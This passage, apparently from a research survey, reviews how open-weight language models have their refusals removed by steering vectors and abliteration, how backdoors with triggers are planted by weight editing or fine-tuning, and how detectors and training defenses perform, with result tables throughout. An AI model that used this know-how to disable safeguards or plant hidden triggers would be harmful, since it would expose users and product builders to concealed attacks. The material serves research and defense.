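| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

On Llama-3.1 8B, the deliberate vectors worked 57 or 86 percent of the time, compared with an average of 4.6 percent for random ones. The studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain. Neither method was consistently better, so someone who knew only one would have failed on several models. Trying both takes some competence but doesn't require understanding how the models refuse.

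These two methods failed on GPT-OSS-120B, which either refused or produced gibberish at nearly every strength the researchers tried, but another method might work. The scores are also weak evidence of how useful the answers were. Grok-4 counted one answer about counterfeiting as compliance, though it told the user little more than to replace real money with fake money. Like abliteration, steering with a vector can make a model comply without making it more capable.

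Steering adds little to the methods in earlier sections for someone who already has the weights. An abliterated model is easier to share than a steered one and needs no special software to run. Cao's vectors also required fine-tuning a model first, so whoever made a vector could have used the fine-tuned model instead. A finished vector is useful mainly to someone who can steer a model but can't train it.

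### Steering as a service

Some companies let customers steer models hosted on the company's servers. Korznikov and colleagues tested Goodfire's API, which let users steer Llama-3.1 8B with labeled SAE features. They applied the brand-identity feature, which a company might reasonably use to control its writing style, at its default strength. The model then wrote a phishing email, a blackmail message and other material that it would normally refuse to write.

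The added risk in that case was small because anyone can download Llama-3.1 8B and remove its refusals. The risk would be much larger if a developer offered steering on a capable closed model. Customers would gain limited write access to the model's activations, and according to *The Rogue Scalpel*, that would be enough to weaken refusals without access to the weights.

The modal-verb result suggests that offering only features with innocent labels would not be enough to prevent misuse. Testing each feature on a few harmful requests would also miss many problems, because success on one request is a poor predictor of success on the next. Filtering the model's answers seems more promising, because a filter can be applied without knowing which vector the customer used. The provider can also limit steering strength and watch for customers who send the same request repeatedly with different vectors.

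Customers may also bring vectors or steering data from other people. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, report that someone who tampers with shared data can produce a vector that still steers the model as advertised but raises the attack success rate to between 20 and 55 percent. Removing the refusal direction from the vectors reversed about 82 percent of the increase. This was a much better result than Li and colleagues got with ordinary vectors, presumably because the tampering targeted that direction.

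Even a provider that chooses every steering vector itself has to check them. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model against attacks before release, and again whenever the vector or its strength changes. Safety results for the original model don't apply to the steered one, even if the developer only wanted it to produce JSON.

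## Implanting backdoors by editing weights

Unlike steering, an edit to the weights stays in every copy of the model. The best-known method for making small, precise edits began as a way to study how models store facts. Other researchers have since used much the same calculation to plant backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only in response to a particular input, called the trigger.

### Finding where a model stores a fact

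The language model GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the model three times to find the part that supplies this answer. First they ran it normally and saved its activations. Then they scrambled the numbers that represent the landmark's name, which made the right answer less likely. Finally they scrambled the name again but restored one saved activation. If the right answer became likely again, that activation must have carried the missing information.

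They repeated this for 1,000 facts. Scrambling the name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in the middle of the model, at the last token of the name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers rather than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward parts look up facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

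### A layer as a lookup table

Each feed-forward part contains a matrix that turns one list of numbers into another. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a lookup table, where the input list is a key that stands for the subject and the output list is a value that contains what the model has learned about it.

Suppose the matrix is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns every key unchanged. If the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), the matrix returns (1, 0), which later layers decode as Seattle. An editor wants it to return (0, 1), which those layers decode as Paris.

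The value has to change by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying each number in this change by the key gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this to the original gives an edited matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). To look up a key, the model multiplies each row by the key, entry by entry, and adds the products in that row. The Space Needle's key, (1, 0), now returns (0, 1), the value for Paris. The key (0, 1), which might stand for a different landmark, still returns (0, 1). This is called a rank-one change because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of one list, in this case the key.

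The edit didn't affect the second landmark because its key doesn't overlap with the first landmark's key. If a key does overlap with the edited one, its output changes. For example, (0.6, 0.8) returned (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and returns (0, 1.4) after it.

Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), adds a correction that protects other associations. It uses a sample of Wikipedia text to estimate which keys the layer usually receives, then chooses the change that disturbs their values least. If the toy layer received (0.6, 0.8) constantly and (0, 1) almost never, the corrected matrix would have rows close to (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The edit placing the Space Needle in Paris would still hold, and (0.6, 0.8) would again return (0.6, 0.8). The rare key (0, 1) would be disturbed instead, returning (0.75, 0.25).

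### How precise the edits are

To test ROME, the researchers inserted false facts one at a time. They checked whether the model preferred the false answer to the true one, whether it still did so when they reworded the question, and whether it kept the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should have left alone. These are the results for 2,000 false facts on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

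| Method | Prefers the false answer | Same, with the question reworded | Keeps the true answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the false fact to similar subjects, while fine-tuning with a limit on how much the weights could change taught the model little more than the sentence it was trained on. ROME mostly avoided both problems.

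An edit works in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's most famous landmark, and changing that takes a second edit. An edited model also invents details to fit the new fact. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. The researchers warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model.

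### From facts to triggers

To turn this kind of edit into a backdoor, an attacker replaces the landmark with a trigger and the city with an unwanted output. The trigger has to work in many different texts, but its key varies with the words around it. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore inserted several associations for each trigger instead of one. Three later methods extended the approach to chat models.

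*MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) made models carry out the user's task and add harmful content to the answer. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (Chen, Zhang and Pei, 2025) introduced JailbreakEdit, which makes a model comply with any kind of harmful request when the trigger is present. *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the same goal but also suppresses refusal words later in the answer.

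| Method | Models | Examples | Time | Success with the trigger | Effect on ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | 15 | 2 to 6 minutes | 96 to 100% | Losses mostly under 1% |
| MEGen | Llama-2 7B, Baichuan2 7B | 5 to 30 | 37 seconds to 4 minutes | 63 to 100% | Small on most tasks; unwanted output without the trigger in at most 1.4% of cases |
| JailbreakEdit | Llama-2 7B and 13B, Vicuna 7B, ChatGLM 6B | No training dataset | Minutes | 61 to 90% | Compliance without the trigger within 5% of the original on most models |
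| DualEdit | Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | About 10 | About a minute | 59 to 88% | From a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 3.0 in average ability |

BadEdit's near-perfect scores come from easy conditions. The two models it targeted had no safety training, and success often meant producing a single wrong label, such as calling a positive film review negative.

MEGen's scores are probably somewhat generous. Qiu and colleagues searched each answer for keywords, had GPT-4 recheck the answers without them, and then checked the remaining failures by hand. They don't describe a similar check of the successes, so their procedure could add missed successes but not remove false ones. Using more examples didn't always raise the success rate, which fell on factual questions from 94 percent with 20 examples to 63 percent with 30.

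Models edited with MEGen sometimes mix the planted content smoothly into their answers. When Qiu and colleagues asked one to summarize a news story about a former baseball pitcher, it began an ordinary summary and then called him a dangerous man who should be arrested. A reader who hadn't seen the original story might believe the accusation.

Safety-trained models are harder targets because they can start to comply and then return to refusing partway through an answer. Chen and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary edit made a model begin with "Sure" but did not make it provide the harmful content. Jiang and colleagues call this "safety fallback" and found that DualEdit reduced it by about 11 points compared with the best earlier method. Models still fell back in 18 to 54 percent of answers, depending on the model and the test.

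Jiang and colleagues also tested the earlier methods on the same models. They included ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once. Averaging their results over three sets of harmful requests gives these success rates with the trigger present:

| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10.9% | 20.3% | 10.9% |
| ROME | 64.2% | 58.6% | 48.2% |
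| MEMIT | 70.5% | 66.1% | 60.3% |
| BadEdit | 64.7% | 60.1% | 50.6% |
| JailbreakEdit | 59.5% | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| DualEdit | 79.4% | 78.3% | 71.9% |

This comparison comes from the DualEdit paper, so DualEdit's lead may be partly due to careful tuning. But the researchers had no obvious reason to favor MEMIT, a method for correcting facts. It still beat BadEdit and JailbreakEdit, two methods designed for planting backdoors, on all three models. Once MEMIT was public, withholding the specialized methods would have denied attackers little.

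DualEdit did more damage to the newer models than it did on average. Qwen2.5 7B lost 7.1 points on a set of difficult science questions and 4.7 on grade-school mathematics. A user who knew the original scores might notice losses that large, but could easily blame compression or careless fine-tuning.

### A victim who does not know

People who use a model with its refusals removed usually know they have been removed, and the danger is that they will use its answers to harm someone else. The user of a backdoored model thinks it is ordinary and may be the attacker's intended victim.

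Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker downloads an open-weight model, plants a backdoor and either republishes the model or sells access to it. A developer then builds a product on the backdoored model. The attacker can later use the product like any other customer and include the trigger in a request.

A backdoor that switches off refusals gives this attacker no new knowledge, since an abliterated copy on a private computer would answer the same questions. The advantage is that a company's system produces the harmful answer, in the company's name and with whatever data or tools the company has connected to the model. Other backdoors harm users directly. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which the trigger is the user's country. Only parents in the targeted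 country get dangerous advice when they ask what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and they activate the backdoor without doing anything unusual.

A missing refusal is also much easier to notice than a backdoor. One harmful request will often reveal it, whereas a backdoored model can pass the same test until the tester happens to use the trigger. Without the trigger, the models that Jiang and colleagues edited complied with harmful requests at most 3 percentage points more often than the originals, and they complied less often in five of the nine combinations of model and test.

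The marginal risk of a backdoor depends on how else an attacker could deceive the same victim. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter the model's answers with hidden instructions in the system prompt, so editing the weights adds little. Editing matters more when the victim downloads the weights and controls everything else, because the weights are then the only place the attacker can hide the behavior.

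### Planting the same behavior through training

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a model on examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted output, mixed with ordinary examples that preserve normal behavior. Fine-tuning requires no knowledge of the model's internals. In the BadEdit experiments, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on 67,349 examples took more than two hours and produced a backdoor that worked 99.3 percent of the time. Editing took two minutes, used 15 examples, and produced a backdoor that worked 100 percent of the time. It needed about 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 60 for fine-tuning.

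Editing did less damage to the model than fine-tuning, which was its clearest advantage. On an unrelated test of conversation, the original model answered 44.5 percent of questions correctly, the edited model 44.3 percent, and the fine-tuned model 31.6 percent. The fine-tuned model's drop might lead a victim to reject it before the attacker could use it.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on a single narrow task and updated all of its weights, which tends to damage a model's other abilities. With only 15 examples, fine-tuning took 200 seconds and produced a backdoor that worked 73.7 percent of the time. In the more recent experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B planted four backdoors that worked 89 to 100 percent of the time.

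BadEdit also reports that its backdoors survive further training. After retraining on the full set of clean examples for the task, the sentiment backdoor still worked 100 percent of the time in GPT-2 XL and 89.3 percent in GPT-J. The backdoor planted by fine-tuning fell to 22.2 percent and zero, but it was weaker to begin with because it had been planted with only 15 examples. MEGen's backdoors also survived retraining, working at least 91.6 percent of the time on the two tasks that Qiu and colleagues retested. A developer who adapts a downloaded model therefore can't assume that the training will remove a hidden backdoor.

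Unlike editing weights, poisoning training data doesn't require access to the model. An attacker can get poisoned examples into a dataset that someone else uses, and the victim then does the training. Chen and colleagues consider such attacks often impractical, because the datasets developers use for instruction and safety training are usually small and carefully selected. This protects large laboratories more than hobbyists who fine-tune models on datasets from strangers.

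An attacker who has the weights can use knowledge of internals to implant a behavior faster, with less data and fewer side effects, but fine-tuning can implant much the same behavior without that knowledge. Even an attacker who edits the weights directly doesn't need to locate the mechanism exactly. Li and colleagues found that their edit worked nearly as well across a broad range of middle layers.

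### Finding an edit

If an auditor has the original weights, a simple edit is easy to find. Subtracting the original toy matrix from the edited one leaves rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which show the size of the change and the key it affects. Sometimes the edited weights alone are enough. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the unusual regularity of ROME's rank-one changes to identify the edited layer. It reports recovering the inserted answer from the weights with up to 99 percent accuracy and reversing up to 94 percent of edits.

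Those results concern single facts rather than triggers. BadEdit inserts several associations in several layers, so its changes don't have the same simple form. Repair may also be harder than those results suggest. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a small classifier can detect ROME and MEMIT edits, but that the edits are difficult to reverse without the original model. Ordinary benchmarks do little to reveal them. After ROME inserted misinformation into Llama-3 8B, the model's scores on four general tests fell by between 0 and 1.3 points.

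An attacker can also hide an edit among other changes. *Position* (2025), a paper on the risks of model editing, describes someone who fine-tunes a model to improve it, adds a malicious edit and then shares the result. Comparing the shared model with the original would show differences throughout the weights, most of them legitimate. The paper proposes a badge for publishers who declare their edits, which would help users recognize careful publishers, but an attacker could leave the malicious edit out of the declaration.

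### Features that different backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for signs of a backdoor in activations instead of weights. They found that backdoors with different triggers and effects often change the same features, so an auditor might be able to detect one without knowing its trigger or effect.

Their method compares a clean model with a backdoored copy on identical inputs that contain the trigger, so any difference in activations must come from the change to the weights. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to list the ten features that changed most in each of three backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B. One version complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present, one refused to work without a password, and one replied with a fixed threatening sentence. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

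They then tested these five features on four backdoors they had not used to select them. The table shows the largest effect of any single feature. Suppression is the percentage by which steering against the feature reduced the backdoor's success. Induction is how often steering toward the feature produced the unwanted behavior without the trigger.

| Backdoor | How they planted it | Best suppression | Best induction |
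|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Fine-tuning | 100% | 39% |
| Harmful advice in one country | Fine-tuning | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment labels | Fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment labels | Weight editing (BadEdit) | 42% | 30% |

The last two rows matter most for the risk from editing. The behavior is similar in both, but the shared features controlled it much less when the researchers planted it by editing the weights. An edit may create a shortcut that partly bypasses the features that fine-tuning uses. If so, an attacker who understands model internals can plant a backdoor that this kind of monitor is more likely to miss than one planted by fine-tuning. But this comparison covers only one behavior in one model, so the difference could have other causes.

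The features were also only moderately good at detecting triggers. Mahmoud and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with a trigger gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied unchanged to the others had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The best single feature for each model had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which feature that was.

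A detector with a score of about 0.8 would be hard to use in practice. It might catch 70 percent of triggers while wrongly flagging 25 percent of clean inputs. If 10 requests in 100,000 contained a trigger, it would catch 7 and raise about 25,000 false alarms. It also detects a backdoor only while it is active. That could help a company monitor a running system, but someone inspecting a newly downloaded model has no triggered input to test.

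The researchers also used the shared features to prevent backdoors from forming, by removing those features from the activations while fine-tuning models on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from 95 to 3 percent, although backdoors that cause refusals were harder to prevent. The technique protects developers who train on data they don't fully trust, but not people who download a model that an attacker has already edited.

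### Backdoors that no one can detect

There is a mathematical limit to what detection can guarantee, although better detectors may find more of the backdoors that researchers know how to make. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in certain classifiers that no efficient test will find. Its example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model performs well on every test the bank runs, but the company can get any rejected application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company sells this service to applicants.

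The first proof applies to any classifier, provided the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key can add to messages and anyone can check, but no one else can forge. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier. When the small details of an application contain a valid signature, the classifier reverses its decision. Without the key, finding an input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree would require forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, which much of modern cryptography also relies on, the bank can't do this with any realistic amount of computation.

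An expert who could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check. The second proof describes a backdoor that even this expert could not detect, but it covers only two simple kinds of model, one that learns from random features and one with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The bank can then examine all the weights and training data and still not be able to tell whether there is a backdoor. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, which most experts believe but no one has proved.

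The two proofs rule out a general test that could certify any classifier as free of backdoors, but neither shows that BadEdit or DualEdit is undetectable. The stronger proof doesn't cover transformers, and it concerns someone who controls the training rather than someone who edits a finished model. Some edits that leave a regular pattern in the weights can be detected. A clean audit of a language model means only that the auditors found nothing with the methods they tried. For the same reason, researchers who plant hidden behaviors to test auditors learn most about the kinds of behavior they thought to plant.

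Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for ways to neutralize backdoors without detecting them. One way is to add random noise to every input, which can destroy the small changes that activate the backdoor. The defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the changes larger. Another possible defense is to train the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature-based backdoor can survive this.

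The most reliable option is for the trainer to prove that they followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers they didn't choose. Such proofs require much more computation than the training itself. They also work only when the customer already knows how to train the model and is paying for computing power. A customer who relies on the trainer's expertise has no agreed procedure to check, and neither does someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

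## Defenses built from the same knowledge

A developer who understands abliteration can train a model to withstand it before releasing the weights. The developer can make the model practice refusing while its refusal direction is removed, train it to give longer refusals that depend less on any single direction, or train the weights to resist later tampering. Each defense works fairly well against the attack it was designed to stop, but other attacks often get past it.

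### Refusing without the refusal direction

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called ReFAT. At regular intervals during training, ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction from new samples of harmful and harmless requests. It removes this direction from the model's activations on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to learn to refuse using the information that remains. ReFAT leaves the activations on harmless requests unchanged and trains the model to answer them helpfully, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. After training, the model runs with its refusal direction in place.

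The idea came from a finding about jailbreak prompts. Arditi and colleagues found that one string of gibberish reduced activation along the refusal direction in one small model. Yu and colleagues found a similar shift with four kinds of jailbreak prompt on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they reset activation along the direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. A model that can refuse without the direction should therefore resist many jailbreak prompts as well as edits that remove the direction.

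The researchers tested this by removing the direction while the models ran. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| Model | Unaltered | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The unaltered Llama-3 8B also answered 10.4 percent of the harmful requests when nobody attacked it, so ReFAT canceled out the effect of the attack on that model. It lowered MMLU scores by less than 1 point in every model. ReFAT also helped against jailbreak prompts. An automated attack that rewrites requests succeeded 11.5 percent of the time against the retrained Llama, down from 29.9 percent. Some of the prompts that still worked led the model to answer in Italian or slang. The researchers had computed the direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using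 more varied ones.

But the test closely resembles the training, since both remove a direction computed in much the same way. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with ReFAT and attacked them in five ways. Five of the eight scored lower than their undefended versions on a combined measure of harmlessness, answer quality and general knowledge. The researchers work at JPMorgan Chase and were promoting a competing defense, and they used ReFAT's published default settings, which may not suit every model. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that the original gains carry over to other models and attacks.

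### Longer refusals

Chat models usually refuse in a few stock phrases. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, argue that this concentrates refusal in a signal that is easy to find and remove. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each one gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines to help, and then explains why helping would be unethical. They fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers, then abliterated them. The table shows refusal rates before and after the edit:

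| Model | Ordinary version | Version with longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% |

The ordinary models lost 78 to 80 points, while the retrained ones lost at most 9.1. Editing also damaged the retrained models more. After the edit, 89.1 percent of the retrained Llama's answers were coherent, compared with 100 percent for the ordinary version, and the retrained model's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8. An attacker would therefore get a model that still refuses most requests and answers the rest less well.

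The refusal rates may be somewhat too high. A judge model classified each answer as safe or unsafe, so it would probably have counted an edited model's answer as a refusal if it was useless or gave only the neutral overview. The researchers also tested only small models and one kind of edit.

Their explanation is less convincing than their results. They measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and found that the edit reduced it less in the retrained models. They conclude that these models keep refusing because they can still distinguish the two kinds of request. But the edited ordinary Llama, which refused only 20.7 percent of requests, had a larger remaining distance (83.3) than the edited version with longer refusals (61.0). These distances may not be comparable across differently trained models, but in that case they don't support the explanation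 either.

Young cites a study of a small OLMo model that gives some separate support to the general idea. In that study, more varied openings to refusals also made removing a single direction less effective.

### Weights that resist fine-tuning

Other defenses are designed to withstand fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR. At each training step, TAR simulates a short fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less harm. The researchers report that safeguards trained this way survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, while a few steps can remove ordinary ones.

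A method called SEAM tries to make a model lose its general abilities if an attacker fine-tunes it to comply with harmful requests. Suppose a model has only two weights, and moving them in the direction (1, 0) makes it better at harmful answers. SEAM trains the model so that the direction that improves ordinary answers points roughly the opposite way, say (−0.8, 0.6). The second direction has a component of −0.8 along the first, so each step toward harmful answers is also 0.8 of a step away from ordinary competence.

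Both defenses assume that attackers have to train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav point out that the model usually has the harmful knowledge already, so an attacker only needs to stop it from refusing. They tested five fine-tuning defenses on Llama-3.1 8B, and abliteration still succeeded against them 79 to 98 percent of the time. They also introduced abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the weight edit during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. These are the attack success rates for the main defenses:

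| Defense | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each defense helped mainly against the attack it simulates. TAR cut the success rate of fine-tuning by 26 points, and ART cut the success rate of abliteration by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining them gave some protection against both attacks, though an attacker could still succeed with about two requests in three.

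The abliteration figures overstate what a single edited model would do. Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 different edits to each model and counted a request as a success if any of them produced a harmful answer. This also gives the judge model up to 96 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly called 1 percent of harmless answers harmful, and its mistakes were independent, 96 edits would produce a false success on 62 percent of requests. Mistakes on similar answers are unlikely to be independent, so the true effect would be smaller but could still be substantial.

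The conclusion probably still holds for SEAM. In a separate experiment, the researchers chose ten edits in advance using other requests. These succeeded 70 to 96 percent of the time on three benchmarks, compared with 73 to 96 percent for the full set. The evidence on TAR is much less clear. In the same experiment, abliteration succeeded only 26 percent of the time, while the table above gives 83 percent for the same benchmark and base model. Differences in how the researchers trained the two versions may explain the gap, but it is too large to treat either figure as typical.

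TAR also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4 when Kuo and colleagues applied it, although Tamirisa and colleagues say that their method preserves harmless capabilities. Few developers would release a model with a drop that large. ART reduced the success rate of abliteration on a small Gemma model from 93 to 49 percent, but the model then wrongly refused 11 percent of harmless instructions, up from none.

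### Hiding the signal

ReFAT and ART teach a model to refuse even after an attacker has removed the refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues' defense, INSEP, tries to make that direction hard to find. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests look similar along the direction abliteration would remove, while preserving the model's original refusals and answers.

To measure how well the direction separates the two groups, the researchers square the difference between the group averages and divide it by the sum of the variances. In the earlier toy example, the averages along the refusal direction were 3.2 and −1.8. If each group has a variance of 1, the score is 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5. Training that moves the averages to 0.9 and 0.4 reduces the score to 0.125. Training can't lower the score just by shrinking all the activations equally. Dividing the original activations by ten would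 reduce the squared difference from 25 to 0.25 and the summed variances from 2 to 0.02, so the score would still be 12.5.

If the groups overlap this much, the difference between their averages contains little information about refusal, and projecting it out leaves most refusals in place. The model must represent the distinction in some other form that a method based on averages doesn't capture.

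The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. Harm scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more harmful compliance. In the last attack, the researchers wrote the opening words of a compliant answer and had the model continue. AMRA, another published defense, disguises the refusal signal.

| Defense | Harm after standard abliteration | Harm after Heretic | Harm after a compliant opening | Coherent answers |
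|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 99% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 99% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 98% |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 54% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 100% |

AMRA's harm scores were low partly because nearly half of its answers were incoherent, so a test of defenses has to measure answer quality too. Low harm scores can also come from refusing too many requests. With a defense called LAT, Llama-3.2 1B had an average harm score of 0.003, but it refused 86 percent of harmless requests.

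INSEP had the best combined score on all eight models, but several features of the comparison favored it. It was the only defense tested that trains against compliant openings, and the prompts the simulated attackers used to find the refusal direction largely overlapped with its training data. The other defenses also ran with default settings. When the researchers tuned them on Qwen2.5 7B, the best one's combined score rose from 0.459 to 0.763, much closer to INSEP's 0.864.

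Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against fine-tuning or against an attacker who optimizes a new direction on the defended model, a method Wollschläger and colleagues used on undefended models. They say that INSEP makes the direction harder to find, not that it stops every attacker.

Some defenses mislead attackers instead. Young describes one that plants a strong decoy direction, so that the attacker's edit removes the decoy and leaves the refusals intact. This defense cut Heretic's success rate on Llama-3 8B from 88.7 to 18 percent. Another lets the attacker remove the refusals but makes the model give false information in most of its answers to hazardous requests. Measured by refusals alone, the attack would count as successful, even though the answers would be of little use.

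### Are newer models harder to edit?

Newer models should resist editing better if developers are adopting such defenses, or if ordinary safety training is spreading refusal more widely. Weidmann, who created Heretic, says they do resist direction-based edits better. His alternative, arbitrary-rank ablation, is the broader optimized edit that Young compared with direction-based ones. It adjusts the weights until their outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, while keeping the outputs for harmless requests about the same.

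Young tested Weidmann's claim on five pairs of older and newer models. He edited each model with three or four direction-based methods and with arbitrary-rank ablation, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests it still refused. He had not used these requests to make or choose the edits. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points:

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After arbitrary-rank ablation |
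|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's account well. The two models refused about equally often before editing, but direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer one, while his method did not. The larger Qwen pair is evidence against his account. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused 18 points more often before editing and no more often afterwards, so the edits undid whatever its developer had done to strengthen refusals.

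Most of these differences are uncertain because Young edited each of the eight larger models only once with each method. The software searches for a good edit partly at random, so a second run can give a quite different result. When he repeated the edits on the two smallest models, the refusal rate changed in all ten cases, typically by 9 points and in one case by 25. The 14.2-point increase after arbitrary-rank ablation disappeared when he repeated that edit.

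From these repeats, Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single edited model. The standard deviation of a difference between two models is 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, so a gap has to exceed roughly 26 points to stand out from this variation. Only 5 of the 16 single-method comparisons on the larger pairs exceeded that threshold. He also tried assuming that the variation shrinks when a refusal rate is near 0 or 100 percent. Among the averages and single results in the table, only the direction-based increase for OLMo stood out under both assumptions.

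The results also depended on the choice of requests. Young compiled 200 of the 972 requests himself, all of them about malicious code. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate on these 200 was 49.3 points higher than the older model's, but on the other 772 it was 6.8 points lower. The small average increase for Gemma therefore came entirely from the requests Young compiled.

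The guard model WildGuard classified which answers were refusals, and nobody has checked its accuracy on edited models against human judgment. Counting refusal phrases instead gave figures that differed from WildGuard's by an average of 7 points per model, in either direction. WildGuard also comes from the developer of OLMo, which used prompts from WildGuard's dataset to train both OLMo models. This could have distorted the clearest result in the study, but a second judge still found an increase of 32.3 points. Another classifier rated about a quarter of the unrefused answers from the edited larger models as not harmful.

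Young's results are limited evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve, because each of his searches ran for 100 trials. He also rejected any edit that changed the model's predictions on harmless requests too much. His version of Qwen3.8-27B made with arbitrary-rank ablation still refused 40.4 percent of requests, while a public version made with the same default settings refused 26.4 percent. On a single powerful graphics processor, a typical search on one of the larger models took 18 minutes for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for arbitrary-rank ablation, so an attacker could easily run several searches and keep the best result.

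Even a reliable difference between two models would not show that a defense caused it, because the models in each pair also differ in size, architecture and training. Young did not test whether any of them had been trained to resist editing.

### What stronger defenses would mean for attackers

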